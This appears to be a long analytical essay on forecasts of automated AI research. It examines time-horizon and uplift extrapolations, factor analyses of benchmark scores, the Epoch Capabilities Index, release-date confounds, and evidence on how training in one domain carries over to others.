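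Suppose the best AI has an 80% horizon of four hours, and a work-year is 2,000 hours. If the requirement is a three-year horizon, it is 10.6 doublings away, or 42 months at four months per doubling. If the requirement is a one-year horizon, it is nine doublings away, or 36 months. The choice of requirement therefore moves the date by half a year. The shape of the trend matters more. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the nine doublings take about 24 months instead of 36. In the April update, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

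In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree widely about how much the trend will accelerate. The forecasters therefore added two methods to this one, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI's help.

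Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2 and took 20 as the level that marks an automated coder. He assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. On that assumption, uplift minus one grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

Amdahl's formula shows why subtracting one from uplift makes sense. If AI does a share a of the coding almost instantly, uplift is 1/(1 − a), and uplift minus one is a/(1 − a), the ratio of work AI has taken over to work left for people. An uplift of 2 means that AI does half the coding, and 20 means 95%. If this ratio doubles every five months, the automated share follows an S-shaped curve and takes about three and a half years to rise from 5% to 95%. So even a forecast of steady exponential growth implies a fairly long window for automating coding alone.

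A pure S-curve never reaches 100%, so there would always be some coding that people did better. The full model instead uses a curve that would level off above 100%, so AI finishes the last coding task at a definite level of effective compute. Another setting, equivalent to the difficulty spread, controls whether the hardest coding tasks form a long tail or become automatable at about the same level as the rest. The forecasters can partly infer this setting from how high uplift is and how fast it is rising, which is better evidence than comparisons with brains. But inferring the position of the last task from progress on earlier ones relies on the second premise.

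After the automated coder arrives, the forecast depends on research taste. The forecasters estimate how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how much more valuable a top researcher's taste is than a median researcher's. Lifland raised the second estimate from 3.7 to 4 in August. Coding and taste can reach human level at different times in this model, but both improve with effective compute, so taste can't stall while effective compute keeps growing.

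The forecasters acknowledge the limits of using a single scale. Lifland and colleagues call it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines ability. Halstead worries that poor judgement about evidence, or AIs that don't reliably do what people want, could become the bottleneck even if technical skill keeps improving.

The August forecasts for the automated coder, which assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible, show how far the same model can stretch:

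| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo found it reassuring that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him similar dates. However, he chose the inputs for all three, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

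### The November 2026 revision

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in previous years, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this implied a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI alone. In August, even Kokotajlo had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

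All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define it as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If so, the last research tasks would be automated within months of coding.

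They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending company staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gave late 2027. They also kept only the runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7 speedup, which brought the median date forward to February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because fewer of the remaining runs had AI accelerating so steeply.

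Filtering the runs corrects the model's inputs but doesn't change its structure. If coding and research taste depend on different things, no run of the model can show it. The surprise in November is also mostly evidence about speed, the fourth premise, and provides little evidence about how close the hardest research tasks are to the others.

The evidence for the faster pace is hard for outsiders to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data could help competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

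Not everyone who finds the new evidence alarming accepts the new dates. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks that shorter timelines are right but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the extrapolation. He argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He finds that the length of task AI could do at 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

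Naam blames the tests, which favour well-specified tasks because a computer must be able to mark the answers. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace also relies on scores from such tests. If Naam is right, AI may be improving twice as fast on those tests but much more slowly at the messier parts of research, which probably include the last tasks to be automated.

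## How many separate abilities benchmark scores reveal

Forecasts that place every research task on one scale assume that one number per AI model can predict what the model can do. Researchers have been testing this assumption against benchmark scores since 2023, and have counted one to four abilities, depending on the study.

Most of them used factor analysis, which looks for a small set of unobserved abilities, called factors, that would account for the correlations between tests. Its main output is a table of loadings, which measure how closely each test's scores follow each factor. If a test loads 0.9 on a factor that is unrelated to the others, that factor accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variation in the test's scores.

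### Three factors, then one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models, from GPT-3 to models of early 2023, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56. The Hull method, which chooses the number of factors by balancing fit against simplicity, suggested three. They labelled these comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The three factors accounted for 33%, 17% and 31% of the variation in scores.

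The factors weren't independent, since comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. The fit was also poor, at 0.70 and 0.61 on two standard indices. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives 0.90 as the usual minimum for both. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better on small samples. It also gave three factors, made up of largely the same tasks.

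The study's best evidence for separate abilities is that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). That is hard to explain with a single ability. But only eight of the 29 models were clearly instruction-tuned, and five of those belonged to one family, OpenAI's InstructGPT.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample. It started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing near-copies. Scores on every pair of its 12 tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in humans.

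The researchers expected a general ability with four narrower ones beneath it, but that model gave impossible results, including negative variances. They then ran a parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in random tables of the same size. This left one factor. However, a one-factor model scored 0.814 on a fit index and a two-factor model scored 0.870, both below the 0.95 they wanted.

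A bifactor model finally fitted the scores, with a fit of 0.977. In it, all 12 tests depend on a general factor, and the reading and knowledge tests also share a smaller one. Ilić and Gignac also let three pairs of similar tests, such as European history and US history, correlate for reasons other than these factors. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. This is strong evidence that all the tests share something, but weaker evidence that nothing else matters, since a model with only one factor had failed to fit. Ilić and Gignac also chose the final model after seeing which others didn't fit, which makes its good fit less impressive.

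### Two more recent analyses

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took scores for 156 models on ten current benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Parallel analysis again recommended one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. The loadings show how this differs between tests:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Left over |
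|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.943 | 11% |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.922 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 0.834 | 30% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions across subjects | 0.768 | 41% |

The last column is one minus the squared loading. It includes random error as well as any skill that the general factor doesn't capture, so Terminal-Bench's 30% is an upper limit on the share of its score variation that comes from such a skill.

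Haznitrama and colleagues also adapted three psychological tests for AI. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with a model's average on standard benchmarks, but one part, a set of visual pattern-completion puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. They tested ten models, so the true correlation for the puzzles could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.7. Still, a table of scores that included several tests like these puzzles might not yield a single factor.

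The other recent analysis is *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive, and those on the main benchmarks were similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is close to a plain average.

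A second component was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or running a factory in the game Factorio, and negative weight to video understanding, visual physics puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. This split by developer makes the component unlikely to be pure noise, even though the statistical test was borderline. The component also separates two skills that AI research uses, working through long computer tasks and solving hard mathematical problems.

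### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't count abilities. It assumes there is one and estimates each model's level of it. The method is the one that Ho and colleagues published, in which a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On WinoGrande, the benchmark with D = 0 and α = 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with D = 2.5 and α = 3, it predicts 6% and 61%. The harder benchmark separates these two models much better, but the easier one would be more useful for comparing weaker models.

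To fit the formula, a computer starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A small penalty discourages extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a full table. The missing scores don't need to be filled in, because the benchmarks that models share link the available scores.

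The predictions fit fairly well. They account for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The index also tracks METR's time horizons. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line to some of the models METR had measured and checked it on the rest, the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Most single benchmarks predicted the horizon less well, with a median of 62%, and SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, did worse than guessing the average horizon.

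But a good fit doesn't show that there is only one ability:

- **The scores do two jobs.** Each model has about seven scores, and the same seven set its capability and then check the predictions. This makes the fit look better than it would on new tests.
- **Nothing competes with the single number.** An accuracy of 71% or 81% doesn't tell us whether two numbers per model would have reached 90%. For that, researchers have to compare both versions on scores they left out of the fit.
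- **The errors have a pattern.** Claude models beat their predictions on SWE-bench Verified and fell short on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models, from Google DeepMind, tended to do the reverse. Random errors wouldn't follow the developer.

The index is also least reliable for the hardest tests, because few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The last research tasks to be automated would be at the hard end of the scale.

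Epoch AI now bases the index on 41 benchmarks and also publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. Those separate scores would add little if users could learn everything they wanted to know about either field from the general score.

### Four abilities instead of one

In 2026, a group of researchers rebuilt the index with four abilities instead of one and put people on the same scale. They did so because a single ranking cannot put people both above and below the same model. Most people solve nearly all of the abstract visual puzzles in some benchmarks but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite.

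Their formula for a test-taker's expected score is

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score that guessing would give, θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's four abilities, a₁ to a₄ are how much the benchmark depends on each, and d is its difficulty. The researchers named the abilities, or axes, after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
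|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and mathematics questions |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as software work and freelance projects |
| Legacy question-answering | Older reading and common-sense tests |

The last axis partly reflects which models were tested on which benchmarks. Nobody had run the benchmarks that define it most purely on models newer than mid-2024, so recent models' positions on it are mostly assumed.

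Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Four abilities are hard to estimate from six scores, so the researchers had to add assumptions, known as Bayesian priors. Without them, repeated runs settled on two different sets of abilities. The researchers first required an expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. The runs still disagreed until the researchers also assumed that each new release in a model family would probably improve on the one before. With three abilities instead of four, the runs did not agree even under all these assumptions.

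They then compared versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts each score from all the others. The four-axis version beat the one-axis index by about 1,000 ± 33 and a four-axis version without the added assumptions by about 107 ± 18, so roughly nine tenths of the improvement over the one-axis index seems to come from having more axes.

This is better evidence against a single ability than any share of variation explained, because it comes from predicting scores that weren't used to fit the model. But the comparison included people and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single axis was bound to get wrong. Some of the gain must come from telling people apart from AI models, and the comparison doesn't show how much would remain with AI models alone.

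The formula also lets one strong ability make up for a weak one. If a benchmark depends equally on two abilities, a model with levels of 3 and −1 gets the same predicted score as a model with 1 and 1. An AI that writes excellent code but picks useless experiments would therefore look as good as a balanced one. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, which is closer to how research works, but the calculation did not converge.

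### Why the counts disagree

Kearns also cites Ruan and colleagues (2024), who used principal components to predict how models would score on tests they hadn't been given.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Abilities reported | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | 3 | about 80% |
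| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | up to 39 | 1 clear, 1 borderline | about 50% |

Part of the disagreement is only a difference in bookkeeping. After finding three factors, Burnell and colleagues rotated them, which means dividing up the same variation differently so that each test depends mainly on one factor. This spreads whatever is common to all the tests over three factors, so their 33% can't be compared with the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues report. The average correlation r between k tests gives a fairer comparison, because it sets a minimum for the first principal component:

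share of the first component ≥ (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With 27 tests and r = 0.56, the general component accounts for 58% of the variance. With Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests and r = 0.73, it accounts for 75%. The data behind the three-factor result therefore also contain a large general component.

Kearns points out that component analysis also treats all variation as shared, while factor analysis sets some aside as specific to each test, such as a model's trouble with one benchmark's answer format. The share of variation that the first component captures also depends on the number of tests. With seven unrelated tests it would be at least 14%, and with 39 it could be as low as 3%, so a large share is easier to reach with fewer tests.

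The number of abilities a study finds depends partly on which tests it includes. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor rests mainly on four tests of predicting text. Ilić and Gignac included no such tests, so they couldn't have found the factor. They did include three groups of knowledge questions that correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, which is close to counting one test three times, and they acknowledge that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor. A test's label is also an unreliable guide to what it measures. Their lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses a finer analysis and gets the opposite effect, splitting broad abilities such as reasoning and language understanding into several distinct skills.

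Factor analysis only detects differences between the models in the sample. The ADeLe Team, which rates test questions on 18 abilities chosen in advance, points out that an ability will not show up as a factor if nearly all models have it or nearly all lack it. For example, if no model can yet choose good experiments, that skill will not appear as a factor.

The ADeLe Team is promoting its own method, but the method offers a way round this problem, because people can rate what a task demands before any AI can do it. The team compares those ratings with a model's profile to predict which questions it will answer correctly. On new kinds of task, the method ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model (guessing would give 50%). However, choosing 18 abilities in advance doesn't show that models have 18 abilities that vary separately.

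**Missing scores.** Burnell and colleagues dropped tasks that were missing scores for too many models. For its component analysis, Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five models whose other scores were most similar. If a model is unusually bad at operating a computer but was never tested on it, those five models are probably better at it, so the filled-in score hides the weakness. Filling gaps this way tends to make models look more alike than they are, which favours finding a single component.

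Almost all these analyses start from one total score per benchmark. Two models can both score 50% even if one solved only the algebra problems and the other only the geometry problems. A total hides that difference, and it also averages out luck. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, each with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Benchmarks with hundreds of questions correlate more strongly partly because they are more precise.

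Ilić and Gignac cite research that parallel analysis, a rule for deciding how many factors to keep, picks the wrong number in about a quarter of cases. It is also biased against skills that only one test measures. Suppose nine of ten tests measure general ability perfectly and the tenth measures research judgement, which is unrelated to general ability. The first component captures 90% of the variation and the second captures 10%, or one test's worth. In random data for 156 models and ten tests, the second component typically captures about 1.3 tests' worth, so parallel analysis would reject the judgement factor and report a single ability. If two tests measured judgement, its component would capture two tests' worth and parallel analysis would keep it.

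### How far a research skill could lag

If a general factor accounts for 75% of the variance in a test's scores, a typical model scores half a standard deviation (the square root of the unexplained 25%) above or below the factor's prediction. The typical error is 0.71 standard deviations if the factor accounts for half the variance, as in Epoch AI's analysis, and 0.22 if it accounts for 95%. If the best models improve by one standard deviation a year on a test of research skill, a typical shortfall would delay them by six months if the factor accounts for 75% of the variance, more than eight months at 50% and almost three at 95%.

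These percentages depend on how much the sampled models vary in general ability. Suppose a model's ability at a research skill typically differs from its general ability by 0.3 units on Ho and colleagues' scale. If general ability also has a spread of 0.3 units across the sample, the general factor accounts for half the variation in that skill. If the spread is 0.9 units, it accounts for 90%. In both samples, the 0.3-unit difference corresponds to a delay of about six and a half months, because Ho and colleagues found that the best models gain 0.55 units a year.

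A delay that affects every model equally adds no unexplained variation, so even if one factor accounted for all the variation, tasks could still differ widely in difficulty.

The four-axis model gives some idea of how uneven progress is. By the researchers' estimate, AI models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning by August 2026. On agentic tasks, the best models were only about level with skilled generalists, and if the trend continues, they would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. On abstract puzzles, they would pass individual experts in spring 2027 and top performers in mid-2028. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moves some of these dates by months or years. The scientific axis also mostly rewards broad recall, so passing experts on it doesn't mean that AI can do their research.

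## Why scores rise together: shared ability, shared dates or shared investment

Researchers disagree about how many abilities lie behind AI test scores, but their analyses all find that most tests share much of their variation. Forecasters who use this finding to predict research automation have to assume that whatever lifts today's scores together will also lift performance on tasks that no AI can do yet. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on why the scores rise together.

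### Two worlds with the same scores

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. A developer can improve the model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and work on one does not improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers invest in each ability.

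AI has looked narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text began to beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Suppose a developer releases four models a year apart, and they score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in both coding and mathematics. In the deep world, the developer raised one ability three times. In the contingent world, it paid for three rounds of coding training and three of mathematics training. The scores correlate perfectly either way, and a principal component analysis would find one component that explains all the variance. But if the developer had stopped paying for mathematics training after the first model, the mathematics score would still have reached 80 in the deep world, while in the contingent world it would have stayed at 20.

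Burnham sees a little evidence for the contingent world in Epoch AI's second component, which separates Claude models from OpenAI's. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models became very good at agentic coding but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, since in a deep world they would have less reason to buy practice tasks for each industry. But he grants that they could be buying this data even if the training carries over well between fields.

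Burnham proposes testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training. If scores on it still followed general capability, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. He also suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly get more attention, which would bias the search towards exceptions to the general pattern.

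### What release dates do to a correlation

Scores can also correlate simply because newer models are better than older ones. Suppose two skills have nothing to do with each other, but each improves by 1 unit a year. A model's level of each skill is its release date in years plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25, so a typical model is half a unit above or below the trend. If models come out evenly over T years, the variance of their release dates is T²/12, and the correlation between the skills is

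correlation = (T²/12) / (T²/12 + 0.25)

| Period over which the models came out | Variance due to dates | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 1 year | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 3 years | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 years | 3.00 | 0.92 |

The skills are equally unrelated in every row. A tester who compared models from a single half-year would conclude that the skills have almost nothing in common, but one who compared models spanning six years would see a strong general factor.

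Epoch AI compared how its benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The method description and Epoch AI's newsletter post both count 15 benchmarks, after excluding those with too few models in common, but the summary of the analysis gives the number as 17.

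Each remaining pair had at least five models in common, but two unrelated benchmarks with exactly five in common would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that release dates affect the results. METR's time-horizon measurements run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench only covers models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those on other benchmarks.

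In the invented example, unrelated skills correlate at about 0.73 when the models' release dates span roughly three years. A correlation of this size can therefore arise without any shared ability. The match with Epoch AI's benchmarks doesn't show that they measure unrelated skills, because the noise in the example is made up.

The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 could reflect a general ability, since separate skills should make coding tests agree with each other much more than with mathematics tests, but a wide spread of release dates also shrinks the gap. Suppose two coding tests share four fifths of their noise, while a coding test and a mathematics test share none. Among models released within the same six months, the coding tests would correlate at 0.82 and the mixed pair at 0.08. Among models released over six years, the figures would be 0.98 and 0.92.

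### Removing the dates

One way to deal with this is to subtract the part of each score that the release date predicts. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores, so most of his analysis uses four or five benchmarks. The set of five covers general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and graduate-level science, and 19 models had scores on all five.

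The first principal component of those five benchmarks captured 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line of score against release date for each benchmark and kept only each model's distance from the line. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing the date trend lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share from 90% to 77%. A parallel analysis still found one factor.

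Dates therefore inflate the general factor but don't create all of it. But 77% may still be too high. AI scores don't rise in a straight line, and if progress on all five benchmarks sped up at the same time, the scores would still share a trend after adjusting for dates. This adjustment also doesn't remove differences in budget. Krakauer's sample includes large and small versions of Claude 3, which came out together, and the larger, more expensive ones would probably do better on every test whether or not one general ability exists.

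He also looked at models from the same period, using the four benchmarks other than graduate-level science:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as the rise and fall of a general factor. At first, every laboratory trained bigger models on more text, so all skills improved together. Later, laboratories began to specialise, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, pulled ahead on difficult mathematics and science.

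The 64% is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would capture roughly 60% of the variation by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor in this group.

The fall in the first component from 92% to 80% is based on seven or eight models in each period. With graduate-level science included, it fell to 77%. Krakauer argues that dates can't explain the fall, because little progress happens within six months. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, and in the invented example a longer period raises the correlation even if nothing else changes. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for the better models to stand out. Both effects would make the general factor look weaker even if the underlying abilities had stayed the same.

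Krakauer concluded that gains in one skill come at the expense of another, but his data don't show this. He subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. The first component gives nearly equal weight to all five benchmarks, so each model's leftovers must add up to about zero. If a model does better than predicted on one test, it must do worse than predicted on others. With five tests, this forces the average correlation between the leftovers to about −0.25, and he found −0.24.

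Some of the pattern remains without this subtraction. When he removed only the effect of dates, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science at 0.86 and school arithmetic with programming at 0.90, but arithmetic correlated with graduate-level science at only 0.47. Similar skills do seem to rise together more closely than others, though all ten correlations were positive.

### One ability or many overlapping ones

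Krakauer compares the question to an old dispute about human intelligence. Charles Spearman proposed the general factor g in 1904 and thought of it as mental energy. Arthur Jensen later suggested that it might be the speed or efficiency of the brain. In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores.

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed the rival sampling model, in which tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes. Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent processes, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 processes, so they correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component captures about 55% of the variation, which is in the middle of the range for people.

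Spearman's defenders can answer that general factors from independently built sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, and that the factor predicts success at school and work. But Thomson's account would also predict close agreement between large sets of tests, because each set would draw on nearly all the processes. In a third account, mutualism, test scores correlate because abilities help each other grow.

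All three explanations have counterparts in AI. Krakauer suggests that a shared mechanism, such as the neural network design that nearly all language models use, would be closer to Spearman's general ability. Correlations that come from overlapping training text would be closer to Thomson's view. Mutualism could work inside a model, for example if better coding let it check its mathematics. It could also work through money, since a company that earns more from coding can afford more training in mathematics.

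These accounts lead to different forecasts for a research task that no AI can do yet. If Spearman's account applies, raising the general ability will eventually bring the task within reach. If Thomson's does, improvement on existing tests will help only to the extent that the new task uses the same processes. If scores rise together because of shared investment, AI will get better at the task when someone pays for work on it.

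### Is the general factor just size?

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers set during training. Bigger models tend to do better on almost every test. Researchers have measured how predictably performance improves with scale, and call these patterns scaling laws. Kearns, in a master's thesis at Oxford, suspected that the general factor in AI scores might be little more than a stand-in for size.

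Kearns compared factor models, which ignore an AI model's size, with the scaling-law approach of Ruan and colleagues, who predict new scores from principal components, and then combined the two. In his version, size influences abilities, which influence scores, with a separate error for each test.

His data covered 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic problems. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size predicts. An ordinary factor model gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. His combined model gave two main factors, at 41% and 36%, and a smaller one at 14%. He concluded that the dominant factor was a proxy for model size.

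That conclusion is stronger than his results support. Size explained less than half the variation in the dominant factor. He had also transformed the scores to allow for their S-shaped rise with size. When he fitted an ordinary factor model to the transformed scores without using size, the dominant factor split in almost the same way, into factors of 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation alone was enough to break it up. Kearns also kept nearly every model on the leaderboard, whereas Ilić and Gignac removed thousands of near-copies before their analysis.

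Even if the factor reflected only model size, the deep world would still be possible. If a developer trains a bigger model on the same text and it improves at everything, a single cause has raised every score. For forecasting, it matters more whether that cause also improves performance on new tasks than whether it counts as "ability".

Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the weakest 80% of models to work out how those abilities relate to the hidden task, and used that relationship to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. His combined model had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' approach and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

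The combined model's error varied widely between tasks. It was 0.08 on questions about a table of penguins and 5.88 on problems about the order of events in time. The same set of abilities can therefore predict scores very well on one new task and badly on another in the same benchmark. Kearns also had scores on the hidden task from thousands of weaker models, but a forecaster has no such scores for a research task that no AI can do.

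### Training in one domain and testing in another

Experimenters can test more directly whether we are in the deep or the contingent world by training a model on one skill and measuring the others. Most recent experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the better attempts more likely.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, started from the same small language model each time and trained it on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. They then tested it on all four. The logic problems were puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and the other puzzles came from a mixed collection. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

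| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

On average, training on the other domains improved mathematics 82% as much as training on mathematics itself. The figure was 50% for science, 11% for logic and 12% for puzzles. The mathematics result is therefore roughly what we would expect in a deep world, while the logic and puzzle results are closer to what we would expect in a contingent one. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training text already contained a lot of mathematics, so almost any further training could bring the skill out.

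*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar split. Mathematics, coding and science gained from training in other domains, while logic, simulation and working with tables gained mainly from training in their own. Training in other domains helped much less on harder tests of mathematics and coding. The last research tasks to be automated will presumably be among the hardest, so this result counts against forecasts that rely on skills carrying over between domains.

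Results differ across studies. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised puzzle scores from 9% to between 21% and 24% but made coding worse. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games remained poor at games but improved by 21.8% at algebra. The studies used different models and puzzle collections, and two tests with the same label may need quite different skills.

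The kind of reward matters as well. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared mathematics training, in which a program checks the final answer, with training on open-ended chat requests, in which a second AI that has learned human preferences scores the whole response. They tested the models on problems with checkable answers and on conversations, which another AI judged:

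| Model | Competition mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| After mathematics training | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| After chat training | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Chat training improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training improved conversation only about half as much as chat training did. A model that had practised on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers did no better in conversation, scoring 30.3%. Most of the improvement in mathematics and programming came from the first 1,000 chat requests, while conversation kept improving up to 5,000. Training seems to have brought out mathematical skill that the model already had, whereas more of its conversational skill had to be built.

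Yin and colleagues studied small models that gave single answers, which is very different from research. There is less evidence on longer tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a trillion-parameter model on 1,700 coding tasks, and it improved on all six outside benchmarks tested. On one of these, which requires building complete software systems that could take an expert up to 400 hours, the model went from finishing one of 20 tasks to five.

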